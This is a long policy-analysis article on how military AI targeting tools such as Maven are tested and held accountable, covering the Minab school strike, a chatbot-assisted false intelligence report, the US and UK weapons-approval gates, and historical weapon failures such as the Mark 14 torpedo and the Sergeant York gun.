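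The missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but it was a school. The building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. A wall separating the two sites went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, and by 2018 satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and it also had its own website.

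The US target database still listed the building as a military facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. According to The Decoder, the database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The problem also extended beyond Minab, since some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

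According to the New York Times, the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the painted walls and the football pitch were already there. If so, someone could have identified the school without a newer photograph, by comparing the picture with earlier ones or considering that it might show a school.

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, had little time to finalise the target list. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

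Staff could still have found the error before the launch. American targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. Albergotti's sources also described a review that people normally carry out 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Anyone who notices an anomaly during this review can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is not known whether anyone made that request.

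No specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews, while not mandatory, had become routine in recent years. This was partly because commanders had decided not to involve the specialists in planning and partly because of staff cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the specialist teams by about 90%, and Centcom's shrank from ten people to one. It is uncertain whether the specialists would have spotted the school.

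Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

### How much of Minab was AI's fault?

In April 2026 Küsters and Conradie wrote that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude, working inside Maven, had identified the bombed school in Iran as a target. They cited a Substack post and a Guardian article. The Guardian's headline begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing" and adds that the truth is far more worrying, which makes the article an odd source for their claim.

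Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had built the target list. The Guard compound was a fixed site that Centcom would have listed long in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought the missiles had gone to the coordinates they were given. If they are right, nobody had used a recognition program to tell the school from a barracks, so Maven's 60% figure is irrelevant to Minab, although Military Times reported both in the same article.

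The officials who described the Pentagon investigation partly blamed AI. They said some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

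Both accounts can be true, since Maven may have done everything its contract required while officers believed that it did more. Existing defence processes might miss such an error, because testers check a product against its written requirements. If none of these required Maven to warn about old entries, it could have passed every such test even though staff were counting on a warning. A trial in which ordinary users worked from a deliberately outdated list might have exposed the misunderstanding.

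Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is likely, but an officer who approves a recommendation within minutes, believing the software has already screened it, may make the final decision without adding anything to it.

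Albergotti went further than his sources and argued that AI would probably have caught the error. Software can process far more images and documents than analysts have time to review, and a simple internet search could have been enough to catch this error. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. The function is one of dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The military now also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

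The argument is persuasive for Minab, where the evidence was public and obvious, but it has much less support as a general claim. The phrase "some anomalies" gives no detection rate, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has said how many outdated entries the new function misses or how many sound ones it flags by mistake. Many sites change over seven years, and a planning team with a day to check 1,000 targets can't investigate hundreds of warnings. Maven also can't correct the database itself, so a wrong entry remains until a person changes it. Saving the school would not have required AI, because an ordinary link between the analyst's tool and the target database would have shown the 2019 note to the people planning the strike.

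Nearly all the inside detail about Minab comes from unnamed officials, who may prefer an explanation that spreads the blame across old databases, staff cuts and software. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and reports in other outlets credit the same account to Bloomberg, so wide coverage doesn't make it more certain.

The Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike would help, but it has not released them. It opened the investigation in March, and officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The House and the Senate had both drafted provisions to force its release. In late November there was still no official explanation of the cause,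 according to an Atlantic article relayed in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It wrote that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding. It concerns what the attackers had a legal duty to check and doesn't establish how much Maven contributed.

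### A false report about a Chinese ship

The entry for Minab was once correct but had gone out of date. In another case from the same war, an analyst used AI to help produce a report that was false from the start. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing unnamed sources.

In spring 2026 the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated saying that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look at the report. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said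 that it had almost started a war.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, citing CNN, reports that the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts from government databases and produced a wrong conclusion about the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, the kind of document that commanders are used to trusting.

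It isn't known whether the chatbot invented a fact, misread the manifest or drew a bad inference from correct data. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction may not matter much. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that a former official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the original intelligence commented.

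The standard format probably made the error more dangerous. A reader who saw the chatbot's answer on a screen might have asked where it came from, but the finished report gave no obvious reason to ask. Human checking did catch the mistake, but very late. Nobody has said how many other reports the military has produced this way, how many contained errors, or how many of those errors went unnoticed. Experts told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce.

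### Why the figures cannot be pooled

It is tempting to combine these numbers into an overall accuracy for military AI. They don't describe the same thing, as a comparison with the US Air Force test described earlier makes clear:

| System | Reported figure | What the system had to do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Maven program | about 80% | Identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video | Number of images, false alarms |
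| Maven, 2024 report | about 60%, below 30% in bad conditions | Identify objects | Types of object, number of images, false alarms |
| US Air Force experimental program | about 25% | Recognise missiles seen by a new sensor | Number of images, definition of accuracy |
| Lavender | about 90% | Name people linked to Hamas | Militants missed, independent check |
| Automatic targeting, according to Matviyuk | under 50% | "Capture" camouflaged targets | Number of attempts, meaning of "capture" |

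The accuracy figures average 61%, counting Matviyuk's estimate as 50% and leaving out Maven's bad-weather figure, but the tasks differ too much for this average to describe any of the systems. Lavender's 90% doesn't mean it is more accurate than Maven, because judging a person's allegiance from files has little in common with recognising a vehicle in a photograph.

The figures are also percentages of different totals. Lavender's is a share of the names it put forward, while Matviyuk's seems to be a share of the targets present. The two measures can differ widely even for a single system. The maker of the imagined software that searched 1,000 vehicles could truthfully advertise its accuracy as either 90% or 67%.

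The raw counts needed to calculate an error rate for a whole war are missing. The Pentagon reported hitting 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war with Iran. An error rate of one school in 13,000 would be meaningless, because it assumes that the other 12,999 targets were all correct. The UN mission examined only one other strike, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, and found grounds to call that a war crime too.

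Most of the people who supply the figures have a stake in them. Palantir has a product to defend, and officers may want to justify a purchase or shift the blame for a disaster. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can't correct for any bias without the underlying data. News coverage adds another bias, because reporters are far more likely to hear about a bombed school than about a launcher the software missed. If the launcher was well hidden, the army searching for it may never learn it was there.

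## What checks must a weapon pass before it is fielded?

Defence ministries should know more about their weapons than the published figures show, because a new weapon normally has to pass a series of checks before troops receive it. At each check, which officials call a gate, someone examines evidence and decides whether the project may continue.

A small armed drone might circle over an area, search for rocket launchers with a camera and recognition software, and dive on one. Either an operator or the software picks the launcher, depending on the mode; the operator does so on a screen. The United States and Britain would put this weapon through roughly the same checks in roughly the same order, though the stages can overlap. For example, lawyers may start work long before the trials end.

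### Requirement and design

The armed service that wants the munition first writes down what the weapon must do, including how reliably it must find and hit launchers. In Britain, this work begins a six-stage lifecycle called CADMID: concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal. During the concept stage, the ministry sets out what its users need. During assessment, it compares possible designs and turns the need into technical requirements. During demonstration, the supplier develops the weapon and proves that it works before manufacturing it in quantity.

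Senior officials can refuse funding at two points, the Initial Gate after the concept stage and the Main Gate after assessment. The Main Gate comes before demonstration, so the ministry makes its biggest commitment before anyone has tested the finished weapon. If the weapon later fails its trials, cancelling the project is expensive and embarrassing.

A weapon's performance requirement determines which errors later checks can catch. If it specifies only that the munition must detect 90% of launchers, the supplier can comply by lowering the software's detection threshold, even if the software then mistakes many lorries for launchers. To prevent vague requirements, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) obliges each project to define performance targets for stated operating conditions. The project must then show that the system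 meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The directive lets each project choose the numbers.

At design reviews, the supplier presents drawings, simulations and calculations, and the government's project manager decides whether the work may continue. This is a good way to catch poor guidance, because engineers can add up the expected errors before anything flies. Independent errors add as squares:

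*σ*² = *σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + *σ*₃².

If navigation contributes a spread of 3 metres, the seeker 2 metres and the steering 1.5 metres, the total spread is √15.25, or about 3.9 metres. By the earlier formula, that gives a circular error probable of 4.6 metres and a 96% chance of landing within 10 metres of the aim point. If the seeker's error turns out to be twice as large, the chance falls to 84%, and the reviewers know which part to improve. They can't draw up a similar error budget for recognition, because nobody can calculate from a neural network's design how often it will mistake a lorry for a launcher, so somebody has to measure that rate.

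### Developmental test and safety certification

In developmental tests, engineers check the munition against its specification. They can fix the seeker to an ordinary aircraft and fly it past launchers, lorries and decoys hundreds of times without using up a weapon, so this is the cheapest stage at which to count misses and false alarms. Live shots are much rarer because each one destroys a munition. The project manager can halt the work if the results are bad, but must also keep to a budget and a timetable.

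Safety assessors look for ways the munition could hurt people by accident. They have it dropped from a height, heated over burning fuel and struck by bullets to see whether it explodes. They also check that the fuze has at least two independent safety features, so that one fault can't arm the warhead. Under Military Standard 882E, American assessors rate each hazard by severity and probability. British project teams write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. A safety board can withhold approval, and a sufficiently senior official has to accept any serious risk that remains.

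Most of the safety assessment protects the munition's own crew. A drone that fails to spot a launcher and crashes in an empty field injures nobody, so it may raise no safety concern, but one that dives on a bus should. The American standard counts any unintentional death as a mishap, and the British one defines "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". Both definitions are wide enough to include civilians whom the software mistakes for a target. But a safety certificate is no evidence of accuracy unless the assessors have listed misidentification as a hazard and estimated its probability, for which they need the testers' false alarm rate.

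### Operational test

In the operational test, ordinary soldiers rather than engineers use the munition, in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. This test is the most likely to expose a system that performs well only when experts operate it. Each American service has a test agency separate from its project offices. In 1983 Congress also created an independent office above these agencies, under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, because lawmakers doubted that the services would report frankly on weapons they wanted to buy.

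For the largest programmes, the law gives the director two strong powers. Operational testing can't begin until the director has approved the plan in writing. The service can't move beyond a limited first production run until the director has reported to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director can't veto the weapon, and the secretary can still order full production despite a damning report, but Congress will have the report too.

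Whether these powers apply depends partly on how the Pentagon buys the weapon. It has six procurement routes, called acquisition pathways. Two are for business computer systems and services, and the other four differ in their test duties:

| Pathway | Intended use | Main test duties |
|---|---|---|
| Major capability | Large, complex weapons developed over many years | Developmental tests, then an initial operational test; for the largest programmes, the director must report before full production |
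| Middle tier | Prototypes or mature designs that troops can have within five years | A test strategy and a demonstration of performance in an operational setting; no automatic wait for the director's report |
| Urgent capability | Equipment for a current or expected conflict, within two years | As much testing as the deadline allows; officials can accept known faults |
| Software | Programs with a first release in about a year and updates at least yearly | Automated tests and user evaluation throughout development; the law doesn't treat it as a major programme unless an official designates it as one |

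The imagined munition could be acquired through any of the first three pathways. If it is cheap, the programme may remain too small to fall automatically under the director's oversight, even if the army buys thousands, though the director can still choose to oversee it. Testing is still required on a faster pathway. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires "appropriate" developmental and operational tests for such weapons "regardless of acquisition pathway". But without the director's oversight, the service that wants the weapon largely decides how much testing is appropriate.

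The software pathway is becoming more important. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, a Pentagon instruction issued in September 2026 calls for its use and links operational evaluation to the automated systems that deliver new software. Frequent testing suits software that changes every few weeks, and it could catch an update that raises the false alarm rate. It is less suited to a munition whose errors appear only when soldiers take it into a wood in winter, because automated tests cover only the conditions that people have included in them.

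Britain has no independent test office created by statute. Trials units within the armed forces carry out operational evaluations, and they ultimately answer to the organisations that want the equipment. Their testers may be as rigorous as American ones, but British projects have no equivalent of the report that the American test director must send to Congress.

The American separation between buyer and tester may weaken for drones. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach its first operational stage by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team preparing it will also try a new way of buying autonomous systems that stresses rapid testing and fielding (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project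 Agincourt*). A Senate bill would give a similar command its own budget and operational test authority, so the same commander could be responsible for getting drones to the troops quickly and for judging their trials. The independent director could still provide an outside check, but only on programmes that office oversees.

### Legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party, and military lawyers at its Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre conduct its reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy has required similar reviews since the 1970s.

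The lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether it causes unnecessary suffering by design. They also check whether it is inherently indiscriminate, which broadly means that troops can't direct it at a specific military target. If the weapon fails any of these checks, the project should end or the weapon should be redesigned, because the armed forces couldn't lawfully use it.

Poor accuracy matters when lawyers judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate, but there is no agreed pass mark. If the imagined munition wrongly attacked many farm lorries, the lawyers might reject it for use near villages but approve it for a battle in empty desert. If it only failed to find launchers, they would have no reason to object, because no law forbids a weapon that misses its target harmlessly. They also depend on the testers for their facts. An early review allows cheap design changes but has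 little trial data, so the lawyers may need to review the weapon again before troops receive it.

Limits on reviews could make a second look harder. A memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026 set a target of 10 days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons once the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also barred the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Skipping a repeat review is sensible if the first one was sound. The memo applies only to counter-drone systems, so it would not cover the imagined launcher hunter.

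### Release and the American autonomy review

At the last gate, an official decides whether to release the munition to the troops. The official can see the results from every earlier gate and may refuse, ask for more tests or impose limits, such as a ban on using the munition in woodland. In principle, this gate covers both misses and strikes on the wrong object. How useful it is depends on the evidence and on whether the official is willing to disappoint a commander who is waiting for the weapon.

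Under Directive 3000.09, American autonomous weapons also need unanimous approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

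The imagined munition needs this review if its software can choose which launcher to attack, even if it also has a mode in which the operator chooses. If an operator always chooses, the munition counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need the review. Some defensive weapons are also exempt. For example, a gun that protects a crewed ship from a sudden missile attack is exempt if an operator supervises it and it selects only equipment, not people, as targets. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt too, and these might include some jammers.

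The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than these rules suggest. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent after a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. Some existing drones can also complete an attack unaided and have an operator in charge only because policy requires it, so a change in policy could make them autonomous without any change to their software.

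For weapons that do need senior approval, the directive addresses poor accuracy more directly than safety rules do. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. It needs a new review if a substantial change to its algorithms, targets, mission, surroundings or expected countermeasures takes it beyond what the officials approved. In the imagined case, software retrained to attack radar vehicles as well as launchers would probably need a new review.

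The directive sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for the non-AI elements of such weapons, while the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on testing the AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the directive contains no specific test protocols for AI. The three officials therefore have to decide what "sufficient confidence" means for each weapon.

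The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision turned a vague process into a usable one, with a flowchart and a working group, but added no major limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. The Pentagon can waive the senior review, but a law summarised by AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, requires it to notify Congress within 30 days.

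In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 version within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. No revised text had come to light by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules.

### Britain's "aiming point"

JSP 936 applies to a much wider range of software than the American directive. AGORA's copy of *JSP 936* (2024) lists target recognition and decision-support tools among the systems it covers. Staff must apply it from the earliest idea for a system to the system's disposal. If the ministry buys a civilian robot, testers must find out how much worse its AI performs in military conditions.

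Each use of AI receives an ethical risk rating based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The part of the ministry that runs the project can deal with minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI used in weapons merits "special attention".

The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the munition's software often mistakes lorries for launchers, and the safeguard is an operator who checks each picture. The residual risk might be rated moderate, so a less senior official would approve the project. But if operators accept nearly every suggestion the software makes, the true risk is much higher and a more senior official should have made the decision. The reviewers therefore need evidence that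 the operator can catch mistakes, which a test of the software alone won't provide.

JSP 936 also suggests that AI replacing an existing method may need to be "globally at least equivalent" to it. An overall comparison can miss a serious weakness. Suppose the old method finds 80 of 100 launchers in open country and 60 of 100 in woods, while the new software finds 95 and 50. The total rises from 140 to 145, but an enemy who learns that the software is worse in woods will hide launchers there.

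In a cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence calls its directive, JSP 936, "the aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. They may also adapt requirements that are impossible to meet with a particular kind of AI, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. This is honest about the lack of reliable methods for some systems, but it also lets a project go ahead while falling short of the rules. The directive's existence is therefore weak evidence that any particular British weapon has met its standards.

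### Monitoring after release

A munition that passed its trials can become less accurate when the enemy changes its camouflage or the supplier updates the software. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to monitor for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more tests. The independent test director sets standards for the data the services collect. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, British rules require the armed forces to withdraw it until the appropriate officials have reviewed it.

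To use these powers, someone has to notice the errors, including missed launchers. Troops could search some of the same ground by other means and count what the software missed, though they may have little time for that in a war. It is also unclear how often anyone will monitor the software. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials working on 10 Pentagon AI projects, three didn't know whether monitoring would continue after deployment, though some of the projects were still at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

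### The same software on an officer's screen

Suppose the munition's maker also sells the recognition software to a headquarters. There it searches drone video and marks suspected launchers on an officer's screen. The officer approves one, and an artillery battery fires. If the software has mistaken a lorry for a launcher, the driver may die just as he would if the munition had chosen him, yet the software has fewer gates to pass:

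| Check | Munition that picks its own targets | Program that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| Independent US test office | If the programme is large enough or the director selects it | Usually only if an official designates it or the director selects it |
| Explosives safety tests | Required | Not needed |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Required twice | Not required if the program isn't a weapon system |
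| Legal weapons review | Required | Uncertain |
| JSP 936 in Britain | Applies | Applies |

Some of these differences make sense, because a program can't explode in a storeroom and the artillery shell has already passed its own safety tests. But those tests don't cover the software that chose the lorry. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and lawyers disagree about whether a targeting program such as Maven counts as a new "means or method of warfare" under Article 36.

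A munition needs safety certification and a legal review even when a human operator picks its targets. The usual justification for lighter checks is that a person makes the decision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

A program's errors can also spread further than the imagined munition's, because the munition carries one warhead while the program can supply targets to every battery in an army. In the earlier example, the software nominated 135 vehicles, 45 of them wrongly. Even if officers rejected two-thirds of the wrong nominations, they would still approve 15 strikes on vehicles that were not targets.

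The person's role may also shrink. NDTV describes an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine in which AI is expected to initiate actions while humans monitor it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that governments should regulate the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Rules for autonomous weapons would then cover such software, but officials would still have to decide how to distinguish it from ordinary intelligence software.

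Britain has partly avoided that problem by applying JSP 936 to both kinds of AI. Where a program advises an operator, the project team should identify other sources of the same information, to show how much the AI influences the decision. In the headquarters example, that might mean a second sensor or an analyst who hasn't seen the program's label. But this step isn't compulsory, because JSP 936 uses "should" for it and keeps "must" for compulsory steps.

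## Did these checks catch faulty weapons in the past?

Weapons testing and certification are older than machine learning, so their record with ordinary weapons gives some idea of how well they work. Three American cases are especially well documented. The navy went to war in 1941 with a faulty torpedo. The Pentagon cancelled a faulty anti-aircraft gun in 1985 because of its test results. In 2003 the Patriot missile system worked well against enemy missiles but shot down two friendly aircraft.

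### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14, the standard torpedo of American submarines in the Second World War, could explode in two ways. Its contact exploder released a firing pin when the torpedo struck a hull. Its magnetic exploder sensed the ship's effect on the Earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead beneath the keel, where ships have no armour.

The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed, built and tested the Mark 14 torpedo, and no other organisation checked its results. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, Newport had "ostensibly" certified the torpedo for combat.

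Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the navy didn't want to destroy any. The cruiser *Indianapolis* tested the magnetic exploder by firing a hundred shots with instruments in place of warheads. The head of the navy offered an old destroyer as a target but prohibited live warheads. He also wanted the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, to pay for refloating the ship if a shot sank her by mistake, although she was due for scrapping. The bureau declined, and nobody fired a live production torpedo at a target before the war.

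The checks missed three major faults. The torpedo ran about 10 feet (3 metres) deeper than set. The magnetic exploder often went off too early. The contact exploder often failed to go off, especially after a square hit, the kind crews had trained to make.

Newport's own test methods hid the depth fault. It tested torpedoes with a light practice head so that they would float at the end of a run for reuse, but a torpedo with a real warhead was heavier and ran deeper. The depth sensor also sat on the tapering tail, where the flow of water lowered the pressure, so the torpedo steered deeper to compensate. Newport's recording instrument had its sensor in the same wrong position, so it confirmed the torpedo's false reading.

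In combat, each fault also made the others harder to find. A torpedo that ran too deep could pass under a ship without exploding, and the captain might blame his aim or the magnetic exploder. By August 1942 the navy had dealt with the depth problem and submarines were scoring more hits, but the number of ships sunk didn't rise. Many warheads now exploded just short of the hull. Through a periscope this looked like a hit, so captains assumed the contact exploder worked. The contact exploder's failures became obvious only after June 1943, when Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disable the magnetic exploder.

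Simple tests that could have been done in peacetime confirmed the torpedoes' faults. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine off Australia fire a torpedo through a net. The crew had set it to run at a depth of 10 feet, but it made a hole at 25 feet. Submarines had already fired 800 torpedoes in combat by then. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a Japanese whaling factory ship, then fired nine more torpedoes at it from an ideal position, and all nine were duds. Lockwood's staff then dropped sand-filled warheads from a crane, from 90 feet so that they would land at the torpedo's running speed. When the warheads landed squarely, 70% of the exploders failed. Torpedoes with new contact exploders entered combat that September, 21 months after the United States entered the war.

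A few live shots would probably have revealed the contact fault. If 70% of square hits were duds, three square hits would have had about a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of producing at least one dud, at a cost of some $30,000. The early explosions were rarer and would have taken more shots to find. Captains thought they affected about 10% of torpedoes, while the bureau thought 2%. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least one early explosion, testers would have needed 22 shots at the captains' rate and 114 at the bureau's.

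In 1939 the Newport station reported early explosions that it couldn't explain. A visiting physicist found four causes and told the bureau that the engineers weren't testing the exploder properly. The bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the exploder, later commanded submarines based in Australia. He kept using it for months after Nimitz had given it up, until a superior overruled him.

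### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun with two radar-directed barrels on a tank chassis. The US Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion to protect front-line troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the army tried to get the first guns into service within six and a half years. To do so, the army used existing components, kept government supervision to a minimum and postponed much of the testing until after production had begun.

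The components were hard to combine. In 1981 the army signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that fixed prices for three batches of guns but tied each purchase to a date rather than a test result. Waiting for better evidence could mean losing a good price, so officials kept buying. They ordered the first batch in 1982, although a trial had not shown that Ford had corrected all the known faults. GAO urged caution, but the Pentagon replied that the technical risks didn't justify a delay.

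The decisive tests came in 1985. From December 1984 to May 1985, the army checked production guns against the contract. The guns met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or 87%, but army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including problems with detecting targets and withstanding countermeasures. Two other shortfalls, whose details are classified, involved correctly identifying certain incoming objects.

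From April to June, an operational test put the gun into mock battles. The results for reliability and repair, from both tests, were poor:

| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures, power and actuation system | 260 hours | 36 hours |
| Time between failures, whole gun | 37 hours | 21 hours |
| Share of time ready for use | 90% | 64% at best |
| Average repair time | 30 minutes to 1 hour, depending on the repair unit | 2 hours |

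The 64% left out the time guns spent waiting for spare parts and paperwork. The army's test agency estimated that, with that time included, the gun would have been ready 33% of the time.

To measure how well the York gun protected troops, the army compared friendly losses to air attack when the York was defending them with losses when its predecessor, the Vulcan, was. The York would pass if it reduced losses by 27% to 36%. The army had only 51 valid half-hour trials, and conditions varied widely between them.

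Evaluators disagreed about what the trials showed. The army's experimentation centre gave more weight to the roughly 1,200 occasions when a York had a chance to engage an aircraft, and judged the gun ineffective. The army's operational test agency dropped some trials because it thought the aircraft in them posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had met the standard. The army secretary's office then called the York significantly better than the Vulcan, without mentioning the doubts about the standard. The Pentagon told GAO that the final army assessment was more favourable because it used more and better data. That may be part of the explanation, but the army also wanted to keep the gun.

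The Pentagon's new independent test office reviewed the same data. It found the York only marginally better than existing weapons and judged it unsuitable for combat. Helicopters had been able to attack from beyond the gun's range, and the troops it was protecting suffered heavy losses. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted the office's conclusion and cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985.

The decision kept a bad weapon out of service, but it came late. By then Ford had delivered 64 guns and the programme had cost $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985). Weinberger still defended the rushed schedule, saying that finishing all the tests before production was "a luxury of time" the country didn't have. A congressional source told the newspaper that under this system the government had bought half the units before it ran an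 operational test.

Even these tests had weaknesses. John Krings, the first director of the test office, wrote that the June firing trials against target aircraft took place under "significant" limits, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. The weapon's problems were still large enough to show up, so an imperfect trial can catch a bad weapon.

*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group POGO, lists the York, along with the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat, among the failures that led Congress to create the test office. Congress passed the law in September 1983, almost two years before the York was cancelled, so the cancellation can't have been the reason, but GAO had already published warnings about the gun in 1980 and January 1983. The Pentagon resisted the new office, and the director's post stayed vacant for many months. Congressional critics argued that an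 earlier start would have exposed the York's faults sooner and saved some of the money.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot uses ground-based radar to track aircraft and missiles, and fires interceptor missiles at hostile ones. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it had been tested for years and used in combat in the 1991 Gulf War. Its main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged it a substantial success. Nine missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, and it stopped eight and probably the ninth. But it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

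The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The most detailed public account is the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters and so would have endangered the Patriot crew.

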